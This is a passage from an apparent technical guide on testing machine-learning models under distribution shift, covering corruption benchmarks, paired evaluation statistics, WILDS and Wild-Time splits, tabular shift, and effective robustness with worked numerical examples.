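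Changing the benchmark can change which model looks better. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. If there are no ties, the benchmarks rank 17% of model pairs in opposite orders.

The distortions in LAION-C are novel but unrealistic, since no ordinary camera fault covers a scene with stars or rebuilds it from other photographs. An operator whose cameras produce blurred pictures still needs a blur test, and it is good if the model handles blur well because it trained on blurred pictures. The score is misleading only as evidence of how the model handles damage it has never met. To test that, a tester can add one or two artificial distortions to the realistic ones and report the results separately. Making these distortions privately is safer because LAION-C is public and later training sets may include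 it, although Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it.

### Whether synthetic failures predict physical ones

A corruption that looks realistic may still degrade images differently than a lens or dim lighting does. Testing this requires physical photographs of the same images, which are slow to collect. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* whether synthetic corruptions can at least show which images to photograph first.

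The study used 1,000 ImageNet images that earlier researchers had rephotographed under controlled conditions, 54 of which used a screen and 162 paper prints. The researchers ran 44 classifiers on these recaptures and on synthetic versions of the same images, made with nine corruption types at severities 2 and 4. For each clean image that a classifier labeled correctly, they averaged the classifier's probability for the correct class over the 18 synthetic versions. A low average marks the image as risky. The simplest alternative is to rank images by the classifier's confidence on the clean version.

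| How the riskiest 20% of images were chosen | Failures found, mild screen recapture | Failures found, mild print recapture |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Ordinary changes (geometry and tone) | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| At random | 20% | 20% |

Suppose 100 of 500 images would fail when photographed from a screen. Photographing the 100 images that the corruption ranking rates riskiest would find about 67 of the failures, compared with 58 if the images were ranked by clean confidence. The corruption ranking needs 18 extra runs of the model per image, which is usually less work than setting up a camera.

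The ranking depends on how each particular image responds. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the ranking became only slightly better than guessing. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing image ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen surviving one, and guessing gives 0.5. It fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for mild screen recaptures and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints.

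Mild conditions are those in which the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy. They include 44 of the 54 screen conditions but only 51 of the 162 print conditions. In another 86 print conditions, accuracy was below 20% and the corruption ranking had an AUROC of 0.51. Ranking can't help much in such conditions anyway, because if 90% of the images fail, photographing a fifth of the images can find at most 22% of the failures.

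The study supports using synthetic corruptions to choose physical tests, but it does not show that synthetic corruptions can replace those tests. A ranking of images does not show how many will fail. Photographing only the riskiest images does not reveal the overall failure rate either. In the example above, 67% of the chosen images fail, compared with 20% of all images. Adding a random sample of images solves this. A photograph of a print also differs from a photograph of the object, and Wei and colleagues had yet to have people check that every recaptured image still supports its label.

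### What average accuracy hides

Ranking images this way requires a paired evaluation, in which the tester keeps the clean and corrupted predictions for each image together. Many reports give only the average accuracy on clean images and on corrupted ones. Corruption turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and the two averages show only the net change.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 vision-language models on 849 multiple-choice questions about images, using 19 corruptions at five severities. Corruption changed 12.0% of answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, from about 52% to 45%, but nearly 17% of answers changed in one direction or the other.

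The newly correct answers are poor evidence that corruption helps a model, because a model that changes a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the right one by luck. Sui and colleagues also interpret these changes as instability. But their percentages are not typical failure rates, because they selected the 849 questions from 4,000 partly for how much corruption changed the answers of three small models.

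Pairing matters more when a system acts only on confident predictions. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images of the same class and a threshold of 0.8. The classifier is right about both clean images, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6. After corruption, one prediction is right with confidence 0.6 and the other is wrong with confidence 0.8. Accuracy and average confidence are the same whichever image is misclassified, but the effect on the system differs. If the first image stays right, the system has become too cautious about it and passes it to a person. If the first image is misclassified, the system makes a mistake that nobody reviews on a case it used to handle correctly.

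Separate records can give a range for such changes, but not an exact figure. For one classifier and one print condition, the range was 17.8–26.2% of images that stayed correct but dropped below the threshold. Adding the number of images per class that were correct both times narrowed it only to 19.0–26.0%. The matched records gave the exact figure, 23.2%. Wei and colleagues proved that a finer breakdown of the errors cannot narrow the range for this quantity any further, so a tester who needs the exact figure has to keep the predictions for each image.

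Pairing also makes the measured change more precise. Let h be the share of answers that go from right to wrong, r the share that go from wrong to right, and n the number of images. The standard error of the change in accuracy is

SE = √{ [h + r − (h − r)²] / n }

With the shares that Sui and colleagues found and one corrupted version of each of 849 questions, the standard error is √(0.163/849), or 1.4 points. It would be 2.4 points with two separate sets of 849 questions and the same accuracies. The 95% margin on the 7.2-point fall would then be about 2.7 points either way with pairing and 4.7 without. Pairing helps less as the corruption gets worse, because clean results then predict corrupted results less well. Wei and colleagues found that pairing cut the variance to about a third for synthetic corruptions, but only to 87% for print recaptures.

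### Corruption tests for vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models with 49 types of image change, most at three strengths, for 133 settings in total. It also ran each model without the image to see how much the model relied on it. The image raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects. A small drop in accuracy under corruption on MMMU-Pro may simply mean that the model was getting little from the image even before it was corrupted.

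To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues divide the loss by what the image was worth:

Relative corruption error = 100 × (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

A ratio of 100% means the damaged image is no more useful than no image. The strongest version of one resampling fault, called upsampling, reached 66% on MMBench. The ratio becomes unreliable when the image adds little. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, the denominator was only 7.1 points, estimated from 532 questions, and the average error was −6.8%, which would imply that corruption helped.

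How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy the models lost. On MMBench, mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. The largest loss for any single model was 34 points, from upsampling. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that these models, most of which divide an image into small patches, depend on the fine spatial arrangement within each patch. Glass blur also lowered accuracy more at its mildest setting than at its strongest, so the severity scale needs checking.

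Some of the reported losses may not be model failures. Turning images upside down lowered MMBench accuracy by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered it by 10.1, but the questions and expected answers stayed the same. If a question asks for the colour of a car, inverting the colours changes the correct answer, and a model that describes the new image accurately is marked wrong. Mirroring an image likewise changes the answers to questions about left and right. Before including such a change, a tester should remove the questions whose answers it alters.

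Small samples are another common weakness. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a compact model of 500 million parameters with a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Erol blurred 100 images that both models had answered correctly, and each model then got 3 wrong. That result is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 8%, so it can't establish that the two models are equally robust. Because the test used only images that both models had got right, it also couldn't detect answers that blurring changed from wrong to right. The models differ in size, numerical precision and design, so even a clear gap would not have shown which of these caused it.

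Changing the wording exposed a larger difference between the models. When Erol added negations to image questions that both models had answered correctly, accuracy fell by 33.2 points for the compact model and 20.8 for the larger one. Nearly all the gap came from one of the two datasets, which counted a caption as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference. Still, a test that only damages images would have missed this difference.

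*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, tests close variants more systematically. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in families of four similar questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

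Each family of these easy questions grew from one that at least one of five calibration models had got wrong at least once, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues did not corrupt the images, but their scoring rule also works for corruption tests. A tester could generate several random versions of the same noise or fog for each image and count the image as passed only if the model is right on all of them. If a model is right 97% of the time on each version and its errors are independent, it would get all four versions of an image right only 89% of the time.

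## Testing on new populations and later time periods

Corruption tests change how a camera captures an object, but when a model is moved to a new hospital or stays in use for five years, the patients, equipment and record-keeping all change. Measuring its performance after such changes requires labelled data from places or years that were not in its training data.

### Splitting by group

The tester first identifies the units that could be new when the model is in use, such as hospitals, regions, users or years. All the data from each unit then goes in either the training set or the test set. A random split would put patients from every hospital in both sets, so its score would measure performance on new patients at familiar hospitals. The developers also need units in neither set for tuning, because a hospital they have used to compare settings is no longer new.

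The number of populations, time periods or conditions tested matters more than the number of cases. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise motor faults from vibration and sound under three operating conditions and tested them on a fourth, holding out each condition in turn. Models given ordinary training scored 42%, 84%, 76% and 77%, an average of 70%. Testing only on the last condition would have given 77% and missed the 42%. With only four conditions, a rough 95% margin on the average is 30 points either way, however many recordings each condition includes.

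The tester also chooses whether to report the average score across groups or the score of the worst group. The average suits a model that could be deployed at any of many similar sites. The worst-group score matters when the model has to work for everyone it already serves, but it needs large groups. Suppose five regions each have a true accuracy of 80% and the test includes 100 cases from each. By chance, the lowest of the five measured accuracies will be about 75% on average.

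### The ten WILDS datasets

Koh and colleagues built WILDS around splits by population and time period, and they call each population or period a domain. In some datasets, the test domains are absent from the training data. In others, the model has trained on every domain and only the proportions change, as when a comment filter receives more comments about a religion that its training data rarely mentioned. Some datasets combine both situations. Nobody knows the new proportions in advance, so when the domains are known, Koh and colleagues usually report the model's score on its worst domain. For unseen domains, they usually report the average score.

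| Dataset and task | What changes | Score | ID | OOD | ID comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in photographs | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Train-to-train |
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue images | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | Train-to-train |
| RxRx1: genetic treatments in cell images | New laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | Mixed-to-test |
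| OGB-MolPCBA: biological activity of molecules | New molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | Random split |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in field images | New countries | Accuracy, averaged over imaging sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 | Mixed-to-test |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | Share of each demographic group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | Average |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Later years, mix of regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | Mixed-to-test |
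| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images | New countries, urban and rural mix | Lower of urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 | Mixed-to-test |
| Amazon: star ratings from review text | New users | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | Average |
| Py150: next word in Python code | New code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | Train-to-train |

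Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones, which matters because conservationists most need to find the rare ones. In CivilComments, Koh and colleagues merged small identity groups until each group had at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless test comments, which limits the chance error in a worst-group score.

These scores are out of date because the models are small by 2026 standards, but the problem shown in the table's last column remains.

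### What to compare the new score with

A model may score low on new groups only because those groups are harder. For example, wheat heads are harder to tell apart in a dense field, so if a detector trained in Europe does badly on dense North American fields, one trained in North America might too. The tester therefore needs an in-distribution (ID) score that shows how well the model could have done without the shift. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get one.

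| Comparison | How to get the ID score | What else can affect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train and test on the new groups | New groups seldom supply as much training data |
| Mixed-to-test | Train on old and new groups, test on the new | One model has to fit both, which can lower the ID score |
| Train-to-train | Test on held-out cases from the old groups | The new groups may be harder or easier |
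| Average | Use the average over all groups, with the worst group as the OOD score | The worst group may be hard for any model |
| Random split | Shuffle all the data, then train and test | The two test sets may differ in difficulty |

Test-to-test and mixed-to-test comparisons keep the test population fixed, so they come closest to isolating the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues did not have enough labelled data from the new groups for any test-to-test comparison in the official benchmark, so they used mixed-to-test where they could. A train-to-train comparison is reasonable when many similar units are randomly split between training and test, as with the hundreds of cameras in iWildCam.

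For four of the datasets, they report enough results to calculate the gap in two ways.

| Dataset | Gap, train-to-train | Gap, mixed-to-test |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1 (accuracy) | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| FMoW (worst-region accuracy) | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap (lower correlation) | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Changing the comparison nearly halves the apparent performance drop on Camelyon17 and increases it by about two thirds on RxRx1. In RxRx1, the held-out cases from old batches happened to include more of a cell type that is hard for the model to classify, which lowered the in-distribution score and made the drop look smaller.

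Dong and colleagues include a test-to-test comparison, using a model trained directly on the target group. In one task, models recognise actions from video and sound recorded in three kitchens. Models given ordinary training scored 57%, 61% and 61% when each kitchen in turn was new to them, while models trained in those same kitchens scored 60%, 76% and 77%. The shift therefore lowered scores by about 3 points in one kitchen and about 15 in the other two, a difference that can't be seen from the ordinary-training scores alone.

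The same comparison shows that, in 2026, specialised training methods still fall well short of training on the target data. On motor faults, the best specialised method averaged 78%, compared with 70% for ordinary training and 99.9% for models trained on the target condition. On judging sentiment from speech, faces and text across datasets, the best method reached 66.6%, one point above ordinary training, while training on the target dataset gave 75.2%.

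A model can do worse on one group than on average even when distribution shift isn't the cause. Koh and colleagues studied records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They set a model's threshold so that it found 60% of the weapons. Among the people it flagged, 36% of White pedestrians but only 13.5% of Black pedestrians had a weapon. When they trained the model only on Black pedestrians, the figure for that group was 13.1%, so a lack of training data about them can't explain the disparity. Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing made the records of Black pedestrians noisier.

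### A new hospital and a changing continent

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 image patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supplied the training data, the fourth the tuning data and the fifth the test data. The model's accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Half the patches in every set contain a tumour, so differences in tumour frequency cannot explain the drop.

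The 93.2% is inflated, however, because those patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches can overlap. Part of the 22.9-point gap therefore comes from testing on new slides and new patients, and would probably appear at a hospital in the training data too. When Koh and colleagues moved one slide from the test hospital into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. That 11.9-point gain has a standard error of about 3.7 points over ten training runs of each kind. It probably understates the loss from changing hospitals, since one slide is a small sample of a hospital. Earlier research suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides, which a laboratory can partly correct.

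Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed the result. The standard deviation over ten runs was 6.4 points at the test hospital, so a single run is weak evidence. Results at the two unseen hospitals differ by almost 15 points, so a sixth hospital could fall well outside the 0.3-point margin implied by the number of test patches (85,054).

In FMoW, the model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. The training images were taken before 2013, and the later test images date from 2016 onwards.

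| Region | Accuracy on earlier images (%) | Accuracy on later images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 |

Overall accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while accuracy in Africa fell by 36.8. The average hides this because only about one later image in nine can be African if the table's figures are to fit together. (An illustration at the start of the WILDS paper shows 55.3% and 32.8%, but those are scores for the Americas and Africa, so 55.3% is not the average.)

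Testers need to report accuracy for each region in the later period to find the drop in Africa. Testing by region alone would have missed it, since Africa was one of the two best regions on earlier images, and testing by year alone would have shown only a moderate decline. Scarce training data doesn't fully explain the drop, because Oceania also has few training images but kept most of its accuracy. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and land use in Africa may be more distinctive and may have changed faster.

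### Why benchmarks cannot show how often shifts do harm

Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. They also describe shifts they left out. A model that recognises cars, pedestrians and other road objects scored 87.1% on a mixture of day and night images and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. It lost one point when it moved from New York to California. A model trained on Amazon reviews up to 2013 to predict star ratings lost at most 1.1 points in any of the next five years, compared with a model trained on those later years.

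Such shifts may still hurt performance despite these results. The driving test measured only whether models could tell that an object was present, and earlier studies found that drawing accurate boxes around objects was harder at night. But the average of the ten gaps in WILDS isn't a reliable estimate of the usual drop in performance on a new population, because the datasets were selected for having large drops.

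The choice of which unit to hold out can also make the measured drop larger. In Camelyon17, the test hospital was the one whose images differed most from the rest. In another dataset that Koh and colleagues left out, the model predicts where the protein MAX binds to DNA in different cell types. The score fell from 68.3 to 45.0 when liver cells were the test, but only from 64.9 to 59.6 when averaged over eight splits, each with a different cell type as the test. The liver data are also noisier, and even a model trained on liver cells scored only 57.6 on them, so a good part of the drop on liver cells came from the difficulty of the data rather than from shift.

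To avoid a biased estimate, a tester should list the groups before seeing any results, test all of them, and report every result, including those for groups where the model showed no problems.

### A fixed cut-off or a moving one

Splitting data by date is natural because models are always trained on past data and used on later data. One of the two protocols in *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a fixed cut-off date. The model is trained on everything before that date, and the tester measures its accuracy in each later period and reports the average and the worst. This protocol suits a model that will stay unchanged after release.

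With a moving stream, the tester updates the model at every time step t and tests it on the next K steps. If R(t,j) is the accuracy in period j of the model trained up to t, and T is the number of updates, then

Average = (1/TK) Σ_t [R(t,t+1) + … + R(t,t+K)]

Worst = (1/T) Σ_t min[R(t,t+1), …, R(t,t+K)]

Suppose a lender updates a model at the end of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and each version has to last two years. In their first and second years, the three versions score 90% and 84%, 88% and 86%, and 85% and 75%. The average of all six scores is 84.7%, and the average of each version's lower score is 81.7%. A test with a single cut-off at the end of 2020 would have covered only the first version and missed the 2022 version's drop from 85% to 75%. K, the number of later periods on which each version is tested, should match the time that a version will stay in use.

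The table gives the fixed cut-off results for ordinary training. The scores are accuracies, except for deaths in hospital, which are scored by AUROC. The last column gives the results when the training data came from all years.

| Task | Earlier years | Later years | Drop | Later years, trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 57.8 |
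| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 91.0 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 78.1 |
| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 52.1 |

The six drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the earlier scores, although the paper's abstract gives 20%. The average drop would probably be smaller for an arbitrary cut-off date, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs for each dataset and kept the one with the largest gap.

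They interpret the last column as evidence that the later cases are not simply harder. The readmission result suggests the opposite, because adding later records to the training data lowered the score from 61.3% to 57.2%. The drop on that task may therefore have little to do with the passage of time.

Accuracy also doesn't always decline steadily. On yearbook portraits, models did better on the early 1990s than on the early 1980s, perhaps because fashions partly returned. Accuracy averaged 79.5% over the later years but was only 63.1% in the worst year. Testers therefore can't extrapolate from the first year after the cut-off alone.

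### How later information leaks into the test

A test on a later time period is valid only if the model was built without any information from after the cut-off. Training only on records dated before the cut-off doesn't guarantee this.

Labels can arrive late. If a patient leaves hospital on 25 December, nobody knows until 9 January whether they were readmitted within 15 days. A model with a cut-off of 31 December should not learn from that label. The simplest remedy is to leave a gap between the last training case and the cut-off that is at least as long as the labels take to arrive.

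Decisions about the dataset can also depend on data from later periods. For the news task, Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 categories that appear in every year from 2012 to 2018. This makes the years easy to compare but removes new categories, an obvious way for news to change. It is also unclear from their description of the check in the table's last column whether the training data from all years included some of the test cases. If so, the figures in that column are too high.

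In the hospital tasks, the ID score used for comparison comes from a random fifth of the stays from the earlier years. Each stay is a separate record, so a patient with several stays may appear in both the training data and the ID test set. This would raise the ID score and make the drop over time look larger than it is.

Pretrained models can introduce later information even when the data are split correctly. The two text tasks start from DistilBERT, a small language model published in 2019 and trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The test headlines date from 2016 to 2018, so DistilBERT's training data probably covered many of the events in them. Fine-tuning it only on headlines up to 2015 does not remove that information, and the measured drop of 9 points may be smaller than it would have been for a model from 2015.

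This problem is much worse for large language models trained on recent web pages, since those pages may include the test questions and their answers. The tester should switch off web search and use material that first appeared after every model in the comparison had finished training, including any fine-tuning. Next year's models will have later training dates, so the test will need new material for them.

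When only older material is available, comparing two models with different training cutoffs can help. Suppose one model's training data end in 2023 and the other's in 2025. The older model scores 80% on questions from 2022 and 70% on questions from 2024, while the newer one scores 84% and 83%. The older model's drop is 9 points larger, which suggests how much the newer model gained from having read text from 2024. The comparison doesn't show whether that gain comes from memorised answers or useful knowledge about that year, and the two models may differ in other ways.

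### Tables of data about people

Models that work on tables, such as credit records or hospital charts, need their own tests. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) provides 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a test population that differs from the training population. The losses below are for the better of two standard tree-based methods after tuning.

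| What the model predicts | What differs in the test population | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of credit risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Low completion rate at a college | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
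| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 4.4 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | 3.4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
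| Unemployment | Education | 1.3 |
| Income | Region | 1.3 |

The mean loss is 8.4 points, higher than the median of 5.1, because four tasks account for about two thirds of the total. This benchmark also has a selection effect, since Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant gap. The voting task hardly meets that criterion, as its loss of 2.6 points has a standard error of 1.6 and may not be real.

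Gardner and colleagues found that the loss was larger where the proportions of the two labels had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. They found no clear relation between the loss and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift. They tested 19 kinds of model but only 15 shifts. If each shift counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. The four tasks with the largest losses also had the four largest changes in label proportions, so they strongly influence the correlation.

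A model's accuracy can change between populations because the mix of labels changes, even if its accuracy on each label stays the same. For example, if a model correctly classifies 60% of people who have a disease and 95% of those who don't, its overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 81% when the share of people with the disease rises from 10% to 40%. Reporting the two rates separately for each population shows whether this has happened.

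The link doesn't show that label shift in the strict sense caused the losses. Label proportions also change under covariate shift. For example, a population with more disabled people will usually have more people on public insurance. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term "label shift" loosely. Their result is hard to reconcile with the finding of Wang, Liu and colleagues, described earlier, that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift in tabular data. The two groups used different datasets and measures, and neither result is strong enough to refute the other.

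As with the relative mCE, a small gap does not by itself mean that a model performs well. The training methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap by lowering accuracy on the original population, without raising it on the new one.

### Populations that nobody has sampled yet

To estimate how its model will perform in a country it has not entered, a company can reweight its labelled cases, as with groups A and B, so that their mix matches a forecast for the new country, such as one based on a census.

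In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) examined when such an estimate can be trusted. They study models already in use, where data from the new conditions are available but labels are not, but their simulations show what any such estimate depends on. One model predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. They resampled the data to make inactive users more common, imitating a less active population. To imitate a technical fault, they set the recorded activity of a random half of the users to zero, as happens when software fails to match users with their listening records.

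The study then estimated the model's F1 score using either reweighting or optimal transport. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departures the model finds with how often its warnings are right. Reweighting assumes that the mix of users has changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with a similar labelled one and gives it the same label, assuming that only the way the data are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

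| What really changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when the population had changed, but when records were missing it was worse than assuming no change. This was because the labelled users with zero activity were inactive and many of them left, while most of the new zeros belonged to active users whose records had disappeared. With both changes at once, neither method beat the assumption of no change.

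Leest and colleagues log faults in the data pipeline, then reproduce both the faults and the change in population on the labelled data. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the faults and the population change separately generally improved the estimates. Similarly, if a company plans to expand into a country where application forms omit a question, the tester should delete the answers to that question from the labelled cases before reweighting them.

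A reweighted accuracy estimate depends on the forecast of the population mix, adequate coverage and an unchanged P(Y|X). The FMoW results show that it can be badly wrong. On earlier images, accuracy ranged from 58.4% in Europe to 69.9% in Oceania, so no reweighting of the five regions could have predicted an overall accuracy below 58.4%. On later images, accuracy was 53.0% overall and 32.3% in Africa. An organisation can run the same check on its past expansions by forecasting accuracy from the data it had at the time and comparing the forecast with the accuracy it later measured. The typical error is a reasonable margin for the next forecast.

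## Separating robustness from general accuracy

A model that scores higher on shifted data may simply be better at the task everywhere, so the relative mCE subtracts the clean error. Another way to separate robustness from general accuracy is to compare a model's accuracy on shifted data with what the trend across many other models predicts from its clean accuracy. Developers need this separation because more training data or a larger network can also improve general accuracy, and a special robustness method is worth using only if it adds robustness beyond what those improvements bring.

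### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's OOD test accuracy against its ID test accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line after this rescaling.

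| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new images collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, new images collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
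| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | Different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. Most of the lines lie below the diagonal of equal accuracy, so every model loses accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 moved it along the line.

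Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for FMoW's satellite images but formed a separate line for iWildCam's wildlife photos. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles help a model more with new wildlife cameras than with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

Miller and colleagues also report shifts for which the trend is weak or missing. With Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs. On Camelyon17 they found no clear line. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50%, the chance level, to 95% at the new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A tester therefore has to plot several models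 on the shift being tested before relying on ID accuracy to choose between them.

### Effective robustness

Where the trend holds, it gives a baseline. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the OOD accuracy a model achieves beyond what the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it with the logit, a function much like the probit:

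logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

Predicted OOD accuracy = expit[w × logit(ID accuracy) + b]

Effective robustness = measured OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

Here expit is the inverse of logit, and the tester finds the slope w and intercept b by fitting a line to a set of baseline models.

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept −0.7. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a logit of 1.386. Subtracting 0.7 leaves 0.686, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 66.5% on the shifted data. If the model actually scores 70%, its effective robustness is 3.5 points.

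| ID accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.2 | 16.8 |
| 80 | 66.5 | 13.5 |
| 90 | 81.7 | 8.3 |
| 95 | 90.4 | 4.6 |

Every model in this table has an effective robustness of zero, but the gap between ID and OOD accuracy shrinks from 16.8 points to 4.6. A developer who cites a smaller gap as evidence of robustness may only be showing that the model is more accurate.

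Effective robustness can also mislead, so nobody should choose a model by it alone. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses lifts the model above the line. For example, if there are ten classes and we replace half the answers of the table's 90% ID accuracy model with guesses, its ID accuracy falls to 50% and its OOD accuracy to 45.9%. The line predicts 33.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so this much worse model has an effective robustness of 12.7 points.

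Effective robustness is also less certain than either accuracy, because it combines the sampling errors of both. With 2,000 test images in each set, the 95% margin is about 1.8 points on an ID accuracy of 80% and 2.0 points on an OOD accuracy of 70%. Near 80%, one point of ID accuracy changes the predicted OOD accuracy by 1.4 points, so the margin on effective robustness is √[(1.4 × 1.8)² + 2.0²], or about 3.2 points. The 3.5-point result is therefore barely distinguishable from zero. With 10,000 images in each set, the margin would be 1.4 points.

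This calculation treats the line as exact, but ordinary models scatter around it. In one comparison by Shi and colleagues, the effective robustness of 36 models trained on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 4.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. A lead of 3.5 points on ObjectNet would therefore be unremarkable, since it is less than one standard deviation.

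### How the reference changes the result

A single line works best when all the models have the same training data. CLIP models instead learn to match images with captions from the web, and can then classify images "zero-shot", without training on labelled examples of the task. Earlier studies had found that they lie far above the line for models trained on ImageNet.

Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was measured on a test set drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score low on an ID test that doesn't match its training data, so the line relating ID accuracy to shifted accuracy predicts too low a score for it on the shifted data, and the difference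 between its actual and predicted scores looks like robustness.

Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies at once, one for each training dataset:

Predicted OOD accuracy = expit[w₁ × logit(accuracy 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy 2) + b]

The table gives average effective robustness, in points, over four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and ObjectNet.

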